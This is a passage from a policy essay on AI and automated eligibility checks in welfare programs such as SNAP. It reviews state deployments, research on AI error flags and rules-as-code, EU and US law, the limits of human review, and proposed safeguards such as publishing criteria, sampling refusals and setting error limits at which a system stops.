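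Nevada spent about $1 million on a product from the software company SAS that scores potential errors by risk so that staff can review the most likely ones first. According to SAS figures reported by Blake, the system helped caseworkers find $130,000 a month in overpayments in its first two months. Nevada says the system has not caused any wrongful denials or delays, but it would have to re-examine the applications it refused to know that.

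West Virginia bought the same product for nearly $900,000 and expects it to be fully working by early 2027. Under current law, that is too late to reduce the state's first two bills. The 2028 bill depends on the state's error rate in 2025 or 2026, whichever is lower, and the 2029 bill depends on the rate in 2026, a financial year that ended in September. Errors the software prevents in 2027 would first affect the 2030 bill.

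Florida's legislature set aside $4 million for a vendor to review eligibility decisions with machine learning and cut the error rate from just over 15% in 2024 to below 6%. Garcia, in *Florida may hire an AI vendor*, notes that the provision is five sentences long and does not make clear whether the software would flag cases for staff or could decide them itself. The legislature also turned down a request for nearly $50 million to modernise the ageing application system. Federal officials typically blame payment errors on inadequate technology, training and staffing, so Florida may be paying for a tool to find mistakes while keeping the system that causes many of them.

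### A simulation of AI flags

The main published estimate of what such flags could save comes from a simulation in *Reducing SNAP Payment Errors at Lower Cost With AI* (Chohlas-Wood, 2026). It compared ways of choosing which cases an experienced reviewer should check before the state pays. In one, cases are ranked by a risk score and the reviewer searches the riskiest files for errors. In another, a language model reads every file and flags specific discrepancies. In the combined method, the reviewer checks all the flags first, starting with the riskiest cases, and then searches the riskiest unflagged files.

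Of the 27 jurisdictions that started at 6% or above, the combined method brought 26 below the threshold, risk scores alone 25, and AI flags alone 19. Where both could reach the threshold, risk scores alone typically took about seven times as much reviewer time as the combined method.

Chohlas-Wood simulated the flags without using an AI model. He started from errors that federal quality control had recorded in past cases and marked the kinds that a model could in principle detect from a case file. These include a mistyped wage, but not income from a job that the household never mentioned. The simulation then flagged a random 80% of the detectable errors and added enough false flags to make 80% of all flags correct, so the study assumed the accuracy of the flags.

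The assumptions about reviewers' work matter as much. Under these assumptions, checking one flag takes five minutes, and if the flag points to a real error, the reviewer corrects it 80% of the time. Searching one part of a file, such as earned income, takes ten minutes, and the reviewer corrects any errors there 50% of the time.

Errors corrected per hour from flags = 12 flags × 0.8 correct × 0.8 corrected ≈ 7.7

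Errors corrected per hour from searching = 6 searches × 0.5 corrected × share of searches where there is an error

If one search in four covers a part with a single error, the second figure is 0.75, about a tenth of the first. Even if every search did, the figure would be only 3. The simulation's setup therefore gave flags a large advantage.

Chohlas-Wood varied most of these numbers, and the combined method stayed cheaper in most jurisdictions every time. But the gap fell from seven times to 2.8 times when searches succeeded 80% of the time, and to 3.5 times when they took five minutes. The paper cites a state whose experienced staff checked both earned and unearned income in under five minutes a case, or less than two and a half minutes for each part. At that speed the gap would probably be nearer two to one.

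The simulation did not separately vary the share of flags that are correct, the figure Michigan has not disclosed. If only 20% were correct, a reviewer would need 25 minutes to find each real error instead of about six. Checking flags might still be worthwhile, since the simulated reviews generally cost far less than the smallest penalty a state would face. The results give states good reason to test AI flags, but provide little evidence of how well a particular product works.

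The simulation's results also don't measure wrongful refusals. Quality control reviewers draw the sample from households receiving SNAP, and the public file leaves out those found to be ineligible. An applicant whom the office refused for a missing payslip is not in the data, so no setting of the simulation could count the harm if a false flag had led to the refusal. Chohlas-Wood acknowledges this and warns that incorrect flags could slow approvals and lead to burdensome requests for documents.

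### Drafting questions in Colorado

Colorado's unemployment office has tested an AI tool with staff who handle claims from people who resigned. *Evaluating Generative AI in Benefits Administration* (Magesh, Martin and colleagues, 2026) reports on the project, a collaboration with the state and the federal labour department. These claims involve a conduct test, because a worker who quits must usually show a good reason. When the claimant's and employer's accounts differ, an official called an adjudicator sends follow-up questions. The tool suggested topics and drafted the questions, which the adjudicator could edit.

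Eight adjudicators worked through 200 old claims, using the tool only in randomly assigned weeks. Two adjudicators with the tool and two without it handled each claim. Six quality reviewers and managers then compared the questionnaires in pairs without knowing which had been written with the tool.

All eight adjudicators called the tool useful, and six said they would use it regularly. But it saved them an average of four seconds per questionnaire, which could easily be chance, and the reviewers did not clearly prefer the questionnaires written with its help. Adjudicators using it asked an average of 4.3 questions instead of 3.8, so claimants had slightly more to answer.

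The result would have looked much better without a control group. In 54% of comparisons, reviewers preferred questions the model wrote alone to those the office had originally sent, and in 31% they preferred the originals. But they also preferred questions the trial adjudicators wrote unaided to the originals, by 56% to 26%. The adjudicators may have been more skilled than their colleagues, had more time, or taken more care because they knew someone was watching. An office that introduced the tool and compared its work before and after could have credited the software with these effects.

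Magesh and colleagues still expect the tool to help during a backlog, when an office hires many beginners, and there is some evidence for this. Two adjudicators said the tool often suggested topics they would have missed. Reviewers strongly preferred the questionnaires these two wrote with it, and the gap between them and their colleagues disappeared, but two people are too few to rely on. As in St. Louis, confidentiality limited the researchers to a small model, and newer models are more capable. A larger limitation is that reviewers graded questions and not decisions, so the trial could not show whether more people got the right decision on their benefits.

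### Turning benefit rules into code

If a model writes the rules into code once, an ordinary program can apply them to every applicant. The same facts then always give the same answer, which was not true of the rankings in St. Louis, and officials can inspect the rule.

Digital Government Hub's *AI-Powered Rules as Code* describes how a Georgetown University team tested language models on SNAP and Medicaid rules in 2024 and early 2025. Without passages from the state manuals, OpenAI's GPT-4o got every income and asset limit wrong for SNAP in Georgia, Pennsylvania and Texas, though it did well on rules that are the same nationwide. When software supplied those passages, the model got everything right except one category in each state. In Georgia, the passages did not contain the answer, and the model gave a wrong one instead of leaving it blank.

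The team also asked GPT-4o to write a program that determined whether a SNAP applicant in Georgia had to register for work. Given detailed instructions, GPT-4o wrote a program that ran and was partly correct. It did worse when it wrote a summary, then an outline, then the code, because mistakes in each step carried over to the next.

| Type of error | What GPT-4o did | Likely effect in use |
|---|---|---|
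| Special case taken for the general rule | Gave an age range of 53 to 59 as a condition of getting SNAP | Refuses nearly everyone |
| Missing exception | Left out that people aged 51 to 59 can be exempt if unfit for work or caring for a child under six | Demands registration from people who are exempt |
| Exception too broad | Exempted all carers, whoever they cared for | Exempts people who should register |
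| Missing input | Relied on school status, which the program never asked for | Program stops |

A program that leaves out an exception harms everyone in the state to whom the exception applies, not just the people whose files are handled by one caseworker who forgot it. But one correction fixes the program for all of them.

Models released after GPT-4o write much better code. In *Language Models and Logic Programs for Trustworthy Tax Reasoning* (2025), OpenAI's o3 did best when it had to translate both the tax rules and the facts of a case into a logic program unaided, while smaller models solved only a handful of cases that way. *Confidently Wrong* (2026) found that much newer leading models could still fail when one exception depended on another. It proposed having a model write the rules, with a citation to the law for each, and a conventional solver apply them.

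It is also hard to tell whether the code is right. According to *Grading Executable Legal Rules Against Independent Records* (2026), researchers have usually compared such code with the government's own software, an existing calculator or other encodings of the same law. Code that copies an agency's mistake will pass a comparison with that agency's system. Accurate code will also still apply a harsh rule, such as South Africa's treatment of every deposit as income.

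### What entitled people could gain

Software that compares a payslip with a caseworker's entry should find underpayments as easily as overpayments. If a household reported its rent and the office forgot to deduct it, flagging the error could lead to a higher benefit before the first payment. Underpayments count towards the error rate, so states have a financial reason to correct them. Quicker reviews could also free staff for jobs such as answering telephones. Missouri's office was losing applicants because it had too few people to answer their calls.

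Officials have not yet shown that either is happening. Michigan's figures do not separate overpayments from underpayments, and the SAS figure for Nevada covers only overpayments. Neither state's figures show how long applicants waited or how many had to send more documents. Chohlas-Wood recommends measuring all of these. The Colorado trial measured staff time and found no saving.

People whom an office wrongly refuses could gain the most from AI checks, but the state tools mainly check cases before payment. Knezek described scanning each case "before that money goes out the door", and a refused application involves no payment. Magesh and colleagues cite an estimate that 44% of SNAP denials are incorrect. This figure probably comes from the federal case and procedural error rate, which also counts faulty notices and missed steps, so the share of refused applicants who were entitled to benefits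 may be lower.

A similar tool could check refusals. *A Neuro-Symbolic Framework for Accountability in Public-Sector AI* (2025) encoded California's SNAP manual and tested whether the reasons in denial notices complied with it. Its cases came from a public register of appeal decisions, so they too leave out people who did not appeal a wrong refusal. Under the 2025 law, each family that a state restored to benefits using such a tool would also add to the state's share of the benefit bill.

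Amanda Renteria, head of the non-profit Code for America, told Axios that agencies should try AI in small counties first and watch for sharp drops in eligibility. Millions of people are already leaving SNAP, so agencies would be unable to tell from a statewide drop whether software had caused any of it. They could find out by comparing refusals in counties that have the tool with refusals in similar counties still waiting for it.

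## Oversight of automated eligibility decisions

The European Union has the most detailed law on AI in benefit offices, but the part that covers benefits does not apply yet. The United States relies mainly on older rules about staff and hearings. Both leave much of the checking to a human reviewer.

### European law

The EU's AI Act of 2024 places its strictest duties, short of a ban, on high-risk systems. These include systems that public authorities use to evaluate people's eligibility for "essential public assistance benefits and services", and to grant, reduce, revoke or reclaim them (SpringLex 2024, an unofficial copy of the law). Legislators reasoned that people who apply for these benefits typically depend on them and are in a vulnerable position in relation to the authorities (*Recital 58*, reprinted by the Future of Life Institute). The duties on suppliers and users of high-risk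 systems include documenting the system, checking its training data and arranging human oversight.

These duties were due to start on 2 August 2026, but six days earlier an amending law came into force that postponed them to 2 December 2027 for benefit systems. Legislators explained in the opening recitals of the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) that technical standards and national supervision were both running late, which made compliance more burdensome than expected. According to the full text in the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), the Act will cover a system already in use on the new date only if someone significantly changes its design, although public authorities must bring all their high-risk systems into line by 2 August 2030. An agency that installs a fraud score in November 2027 and leaves it unchanged could therefore use it for more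 than two and a half years without meeting the new duties.

The high-risk class is broad. The European Commission published draft guidelines on 19 May 2026 and invited comments until 23 June, according to Data Protection Report's *Is my use case a high-risk AI system* (2026). Under the drafts, having a person make the final decision does not take a system out of the class, as the law firm Addleshaw Goddard's *EU AI Act draft Commission guidelines* explains. The Commission's *Essential Services*, a page of examples, includes a tool that flags suspicious applications, because a flag can lead to delay, suspension or refusal even though a case handler takes over every flagged case. It also includes software that rations home-care hours and a chatbot that answers a case handler's legal questions about a particular claim. By that standard, Michigan's MiCARA would probably be high-risk if a European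 agency used it.

The Commission exempts models that translate applications, and models that summarise medical reports if the case handler must also review the relevant information in the reports. The second exemption depends on handlers doing that review. If a summary leaves out the sentence explaining why a woman cannot work, and a handler with forty files to finish reads only the summary, the model has in effect decided her claim.

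The AI Act also excludes software that only carries out rules written by people. Robodebt divided a year's earnings by 26, so a European copy would probably fall outside the Act altogether.

Data-protection law fills part of this gap because it applies however simple the software is. Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people a right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing, if the decision has legal or similarly serious effects on them. EDRi (2026), a network of digital-rights groups, describes it as a prohibition with limited exceptions. One exception is very important for benefits because it lets a government authorise automated decisions by passing a law that includes suitable safeguards.

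The word "solely" also limits Article 22, because an agency can argue that an official who signs each refusal has made the decision. The EU's Court of Justice narrowed that argument in 2023, in a case about the German credit agency SCHUFA. It ruled that producing a score can be the automated decision if whoever receives the score draws strongly on it.

In November 2025 the Commission proposed loosening Article 22 as part of a wider simplification of digital law. An early draft from member states dropped that change, according to EDRi's *The Digital Omnibus*. The Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026) announced the governments' agreed position on the whole package on 21 October. A day later, White's *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus* reported that negotiations could not begin until the European Parliament settled its own position. The original Article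 22 therefore still applies.

### American law

Federal law requires states to use merit staff, public employees hired and promoted on ability instead of patronage, to certify households for SNAP. The rule is probably one reason officials in Michigan, Nevada and West Virginia stress that their staff make the decisions.

The US Department of Agriculture applied the rule to AI in guidance to states (USDA, 2024). It treated tools that recommend decisions to caseworkers as affecting people's rights, just like tools that decide alone, and it left the existing rules on merit staff and appeals in place. Like the AI Act, the guidance did not cover software that only carries out rules written by people, though the department encouraged states to apply the same principles to such software. The department wrote the guidance under an executive order that President Trump revoked in January 2025, but the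 staffing rule and the hearings required since *Goldberg v. Kelly* (1970) do not depend on that order.

Claimants have also challenged methods that officials did not announce properly. In 2016 Arkansas began using an algorithm instead of nurses' judgment to decide how many hours of home care disabled people needed, which cut many people's hours. In *Arkansas Department of Human Services v. Ledgerwood* (2017), the state's Supreme Court upheld an order blocking the new method because the claimants were likely to show that officials had not given the public proper notice of the change. The ruling did not settle whether the hours were too low or forbid the state to set hours by algorithm. A state that announced the same cuts properly would have a much stronger case.

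### The human who reviews the output

Legislators usually respond to worries about automated decisions by requiring a person to check them. Green (2022), in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, surveyed 41 such policies and concluded that people generally cannot do the required checking, so the requirement makes faulty systems look safe without fixing them.

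Even a fairly good reviewer may make the results only slightly more accurate. Suppose software recommends 1,000 refusals, of which 900 are right and 100 are wrong. A reviewer spots half of the wrong ones and mistakenly overturns 5% of the right ones. She therefore approves 50 people who are entitled to aid and 45 who are not, so total mistakes fall only from 100 to 95. But wrongful refusals have halved, which is a large gain if refusing an entitled person is much worse than paying someone who is not entitled. If she is busy and spots only a tenth of the wrong refusals, the agency can still truthfully report that a human reviewed every case, but 90 entitled people get nothing.

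*Human–AI Interactions in Public Sector Decision Making* (Alon-Barkat and Busuioc, 2023) reports three experiments in the Netherlands on automation bias, meaning too much trust in a machine's advice despite warning signs. The experiments compared how far people followed the same advice from an algorithm and from a human expert, and found that people did not trust the algorithm more. In the second experiment, with 904 participants, people were readier to follow advice that matched group stereotypes about the person being assessed, whether it came from the algorithm or the expert. The third experiment tested 1,345 civil servants soon after the childcare benefit scandal and did not find this pattern. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc suggest that the scandal had made civil servants more alert to discrimination. If so, this alertness may fade as memories of the scandal do.

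The best evidence for human review comes from Allegheny County's child welfare hotline. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) examines a period when a fault gave call workers some wrong risk scores. The workers were less likely to follow the score when it was wrong, even though overriding it needed a supervisor's approval. They had heard the caller's account and could look up the family's records, so they had grounds for doubting a score. An official who sees only a flag and the data behind it has much less information. When Michigan's staff began reviewing fraud findings in 2015, they could have checked the two records that disagreed, but they still needed to ask somebody why the records differed.

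A reviewer sees only the cases the software sends her. If she checks fraud flags, she won't see claims that the software closed because a document was missing.

Caseworkers' own judgment may be no better than the software's. Dong, Bonnefon and Rahwan (2025), in *Heterogeneous preferences and asymmetric insights for AI use among welfare claimants*, note that officials may discriminate against some groups, and that their prejudices vary. In the 1960s three Alabama officials gave three different definitions of a substitute father. When Amsterdam tested its caseworkers for Smart Check, it found that they wrongly flagged women and Dutch nationals more often. An agency that switches off biased software may therefore only replace one bias with another. The sensible course is to test staff and software on the same cases and compare their errors. Green argues that agencies should have to show that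 a form of oversight works before they rely on it.

### What claimants will accept

Agencies that automate decisions usually hope to make them faster, and may accept more mistakes in return. Dong and colleagues tested how people feel about this tradeoff in three studies with 3,249 participants. In the first, 987 Americans considered 36 hypothetical choices. In each, a public servant would take eight weeks to decide a benefit claim, while an AI program would take one to six weeks less but make 5% to 30% more false rejections. Participants rated their preference from 0 (definitely the public servant) to 100 (definitely the AI).

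On average, participants would accept about 2.4 percentage points more false rejections for each week saved. Among 1,000 entitled applicants, that means refusing about 24 more people so that everyone hears a week sooner. Benefit claimants, about a fifth of the sample, were less willing than other people to use the AI, by 5.9 points on average. Some participants had to answer as if they were in the other group, and non-claimants who did so rated the AI 6.4 points higher than claimants did.

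The second study covered 1,462 people in the UK, about half of them on Universal Credit. Claimants were again less willing than non-claimants, by 5.7 points. Non-claimants again overestimated claimants' willingness, by 4.2 points, even though the researchers paid them for accurate guesses. Non-claimants who had claimed other benefits or knew claimants did not guess noticeably better. Claimants predicted non-claimants' answers almost exactly.

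In the third study, 800 Americans chose between pairs of AI programs that differed in speed and error rate. Claimants and non-claimants cared about errors to a similar degree, but claimants gave speed about half as much weight as non-claimants did. This is a little surprising, since claimants are the ones who have to wait. Dong and colleagues suggest that claimants may care about other things that non-claimants do not recognise.

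The gaps are small, at five or six points on a 100-point scale, and participants judged imaginary programs in an online survey. Still, a minister who set the balance between speed and accuracy from a poll of the general public, most of whom are not claimants, would probably choose a faster and less accurate system than claimants want. Asking non-claimants to speak for claimants would not solve this, because they also overestimate how much accuracy claimants would give up for speed.

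The UK study also told some participants that a rejected claimant could appeal to a public servant. They believed this, but their preferences barely changed, and the difference could easily be due to chance. The study measured what people find acceptable, so it does not show whether appeals correct mistakes. But an agency should not expect a right of appeal to make people accept a system that wrongly rejects more claimants.

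Neither the law nor human review deals well with several failures that have recurred since 1834. Six safeguards would help, but each has a drawback.

### Publish the criterion and who chose it

For more than a year and a half after 2016, nobody on Arkansas's staff could explain how the state's care algorithm worked. An agency should publish every test it applies to claimants, including the weights in any score and the full prompt it gives to any language model, and name the person or body that approved each test. Applicants could then see what counted against them, and voters could see who was responsible.

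Publishing an eligibility formula is politically difficult because a committee would have to defend its weights. It also makes cheating easier. In Kenya, families with tin roofs allegedly squatted in thatched houses once they knew what GiveDirectly was looking for, and the charity later kept the details of its new formula secret.

Secrecy is easier to justify for choosing which files to audit than for deciding who is entitled. An agency can publish its income limit while telling only an outside auditor which mismatched records prompt an investigation. A proxy formula, which estimates need from traits such as an iron roof, is a harder case because people who know the weights have a reason to hide what counts against them. The agency could list the traits and the reason for each before enrolment, and release the exact weights once enrolment closes. Households that were refused could then use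 the weights to appeal, when it would be too late for anyone to use them to cheat.

### Sample refused and non-claiming people

From 1973, federal penalties for errors in AFDC covered overpayments but not wrongful refusals, and offices then refused many eligible families. An agency that checks a sample of paid cases should check a sample of refused ones just as thoroughly. Reviewers would have to contact the applicant and find out whether she was entitled to aid, instead of confirming that a payslip was missing from the file.

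This need not be expensive. Suppose an agency refuses 100,000 people a year, and reviewers fully re-investigate 400 of them, chosen at random, at three hours each. That takes 1,200 hours, less than one full-time employee works in a year. If 30% of the refusals in the sample are wrong, the error rate for all refusals is probably between about 25% and 35%, which is precise enough to show whether the agency has a serious problem.

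Some refused applicants will have moved or will not answer, and they may differ from those who respond. Reviewers can limit this problem by reporting the missing cases separately and by using wage or tax records where the law allows. Michigan once did such a check on families who had lost AFDC for not returning a form.

People who never apply are harder to find. The agency would have to survey the general population or match its rolls against tax records, which costs more and raises privacy concerns. It could do this every few years, since take-up probably changes more slowly than office practice. A treasury may object to the added spending, particularly in American states that may soon pay part of SNAP benefits. But legislators set the benefit's rules knowing that entitled people could claim it. If the full cost is too high, they can vote publicly for a lower limit, as South Africa's government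 would have had to do if its database checks had worked.

### Give reasons and keep paying until a hearing

Between 2006 and 2009, Indiana told applicants that they had "failed to cooperate" without saying which document was missing. A useful notice gives the rule, the fact the agency relied on, its source and how to correct it. For example, an agency might write that it counted $1,950 a month of unemployment benefit, reported by a named state database, and that this put the household over its limit.

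Since *Goldberg v. Kelly* (1970), American welfare agencies have had to give reasons and offer a hearing before they end benefits. *A Neuro-Symbolic Framework for Legal Accountability in Public-Sector AI* (Sunny and Sivan-Sevilla, 2026) reprints a hearing record that shows how this works in SNAP. On 30 June 2020, San Diego County told a man who worked at Target that his benefits would stop at the end of July because unemployment benefit had taken his income over the limit. On 6 July he asked for a hearing, in time to keep his benefits until the decision. At the hearing on 16 September, he testified that he had been told the unemployment benefit would not count. He lost, and had already accepted that he might have to repay the benefits he received while waiting.

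Paying benefits until a hearing is decided costs money, as New York City argued in *Goldberg v. Kelly*. Suppose an agency ends 1,000 claims a month, each worth $300 a month. A tenth of the claimants ask for a hearing, hearings take two months, and 60 of the 100 lose. The agency pays $36,000 to people who turn out not to qualify and $24,000 to people who would otherwise have gone two months without help. Faster hearings would reduce the $36,000. The agency can also recover some of it, but the fear of a debt may put off people with good cases. Limiting recovery to claimants who knowingly gave false information would remove much of that fear, but the agency would then have to write off most of what it paid to the others who lost.

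Continued payment doesn't help new applicants, who have no payments to continue. SNAP partly addresses this by requiring states to help the poorest applicants within seven days and letting states verify most of the facts afterwards. Other benefit programs could do the same when an automated check raises a doubt that nobody has yet investigated.

Software can test whether a stated reason could justify a decision. In a system first described in 2025, Sunny and Sivan-Sevilla used OpenAI's o1 to translate the rules in California's SNAP manual into logical statements, each linked to its legal source. One statement is that if a household's gross income exceeds the limit for its size, it is not eligible. The model also translated the reason given in the agency's notice into this form. A solver, a program that looks for contradictions, then tested whether the law, the facts, the stated reason and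 the outcome could all be true together. If not, the solver listed the rules involved in the conflict.

The test used 50 cases from California's hearing records, ten in each of five areas such as income and citizenship. To create faulty notices, Sunny and Sivan-Sevilla kept the stated reason and reversed the outcome, so a notice might approve the Target worker because his income was too high. The system distinguished sound notices from faulty ones about 98% of the time. It was worse at identifying the rule in question, scoring 0.83 out of 1 for citizenship cases and 0.51 for income cases.

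A clerk would easily notice a letter like that, so these results are weak evidence of how the system would handle the subtler faults in real notices. The system also checks a letter's reasoning but not its facts, so if an agency had used Robodebt's averaging and wrongly put a woman over an income limit, its letter refusing her for excess income would have passed the check. Within those limits, an agency could run such a check on every notice before sending it, and a legal aid office could run it on the notices that clients bring in.

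### Put the burden of proof on the agency

When the evidence is inconclusive, the burden of proof decides the case. Mrs May lost her unemployment benefit in 1926 because she could not prove that she had looked for work, and Australians in Robodebt had to find old payslips to disprove debts that the government had estimated. In Michigan, the agency could treat a failure to answer as fraud. If it had instead had to prove fraud, it would have spared people in the roughly 44,000 cases it later reversed, and would have let people off in at most the 18,000 or so it upheld.

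The agency would need staff to write to employers, as Australian compliance officers did before Robodebt, and it would pursue fewer debts. It would also drop some real debts because employers had closed or lost their records.

A defender of the old arrangement could reply that the claimant knows her own life better than the agency does. That justifies asking her for an account of her income and household, but it is a poor reason to refuse her once she has given one and the agency has no reliable evidence against it. The burden of proof can also depend on the decision. An applicant might have to supply the documents she has, while the agency obtains any records that other public bodies hold. To take back money or accuse somebody of fraud, the agency should have to prove its whole case, including that she meant to deceive.

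Some conduct tests would fail under this rule, because no official can prove that a woman did not look for work. Legislators who still want such a test could base it on something an agency can prove, such as her refusal of a particular job offer.

### Test language models with repeated runs and disguised comparisons

In a St. Louis experiment (Pokharel et al., 2025), small models ranked the same households differently on a second attempt. In FairFund-Bench (2026), most models treated claimants equally when only the names differed, but larger gaps appeared when the stories differed too. An agency that tests a model once, on cases where only the names differ, would probably miss both problems.

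The agency could take 500 closed files and make a second version of each, changing the name and some irrelevant details, such as the town or the order of events. It would mix the two sets and put every file through the model ten times. The 10,000 runs would cost little compared with the staff time to prepare the files and study the results. If the model approves a borderline applicant in seven runs out of ten, it would refuse three in every ten identical applicants by chance.

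Running the same file through a model repeatedly can show whether its answers are consistent, but not whether it treats similar applicants differently. A model that always refused former drinkers would be consistent, and only a comparison with similar applicants who had never drunk would expose the pattern. The agency therefore also needs disguised pairs of files that differ in how the need arose, and a written rule for how much that difference should affect the decision, if at all.

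Caseworkers are also inconsistent, and few agencies test them, so the agency should give the same files to some caseworkers to hold them and the software to the same standard. If the caseworkers contradict each other more often than the model contradicts itself, that counts in the model's favour. The supplier may also change the model after it passes, so the contract should require the supplier to announce every change, and the agency should repeat the test each time.

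### Fix in advance the error level at which the system stops

Australia's government kept Robodebt running for three years after heavy public criticism began in 2016. Officials who have defended a system find it hard to decide what error rate is too high, so they should set a maximum before the system starts. Amsterdam came close to this with Smart Check, which it tested against a standard of fairness and dropped after the 2023 pilot. The AI Act requires high-risk systems to be suitably accurate but sets no maximum error rate for benefit decisions, so each agency would have to choose its own.

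An agency could decide that no more than 10% of automated refusals should be wrong. Each quarter, reviewers would re-investigate 200 randomly chosen refusals, and the system would stop if they found 27 or more mistakes. If the true error rate is 10%, they should find about 20, and the system will stop by chance in about 7% of quarters. If the true rate is 20%, they should find about 40, and the system will almost certainly stop at the first check. To avoid stopping a sound system by accident, the agency could respond to 27 or more mistakes by suspending refusals while reviewers check another 200.

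Switching off an automated system also harms claimants if it sends them all back to an office that cannot answer its telephones, like Missouri's. But the agency can stop the automated refusals and fraud findings while the software continues to approve straightforward claims. It must then keep enough trained staff to decide the remaining claims, which removes part of the saving that made automation attractive. An agency that cannot afford those staff will be unable to switch the system off without harming claimants, and it should know this before buying one.

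Officials could still set a high error limit, such as 40%, so that the system never stops. Publishing the limit beside caseworkers' error rate on the same kind of claim would make a high limit harder to defend. The caseworkers' rate is also a reasonable starting point for the limit, since an agency has little excuse for using software that wrongly refuses more people than its staff did. Claimants should help set the limit, because Dong and colleagues found that other people misjudge how many errors claimants would accept for a quicker answer.
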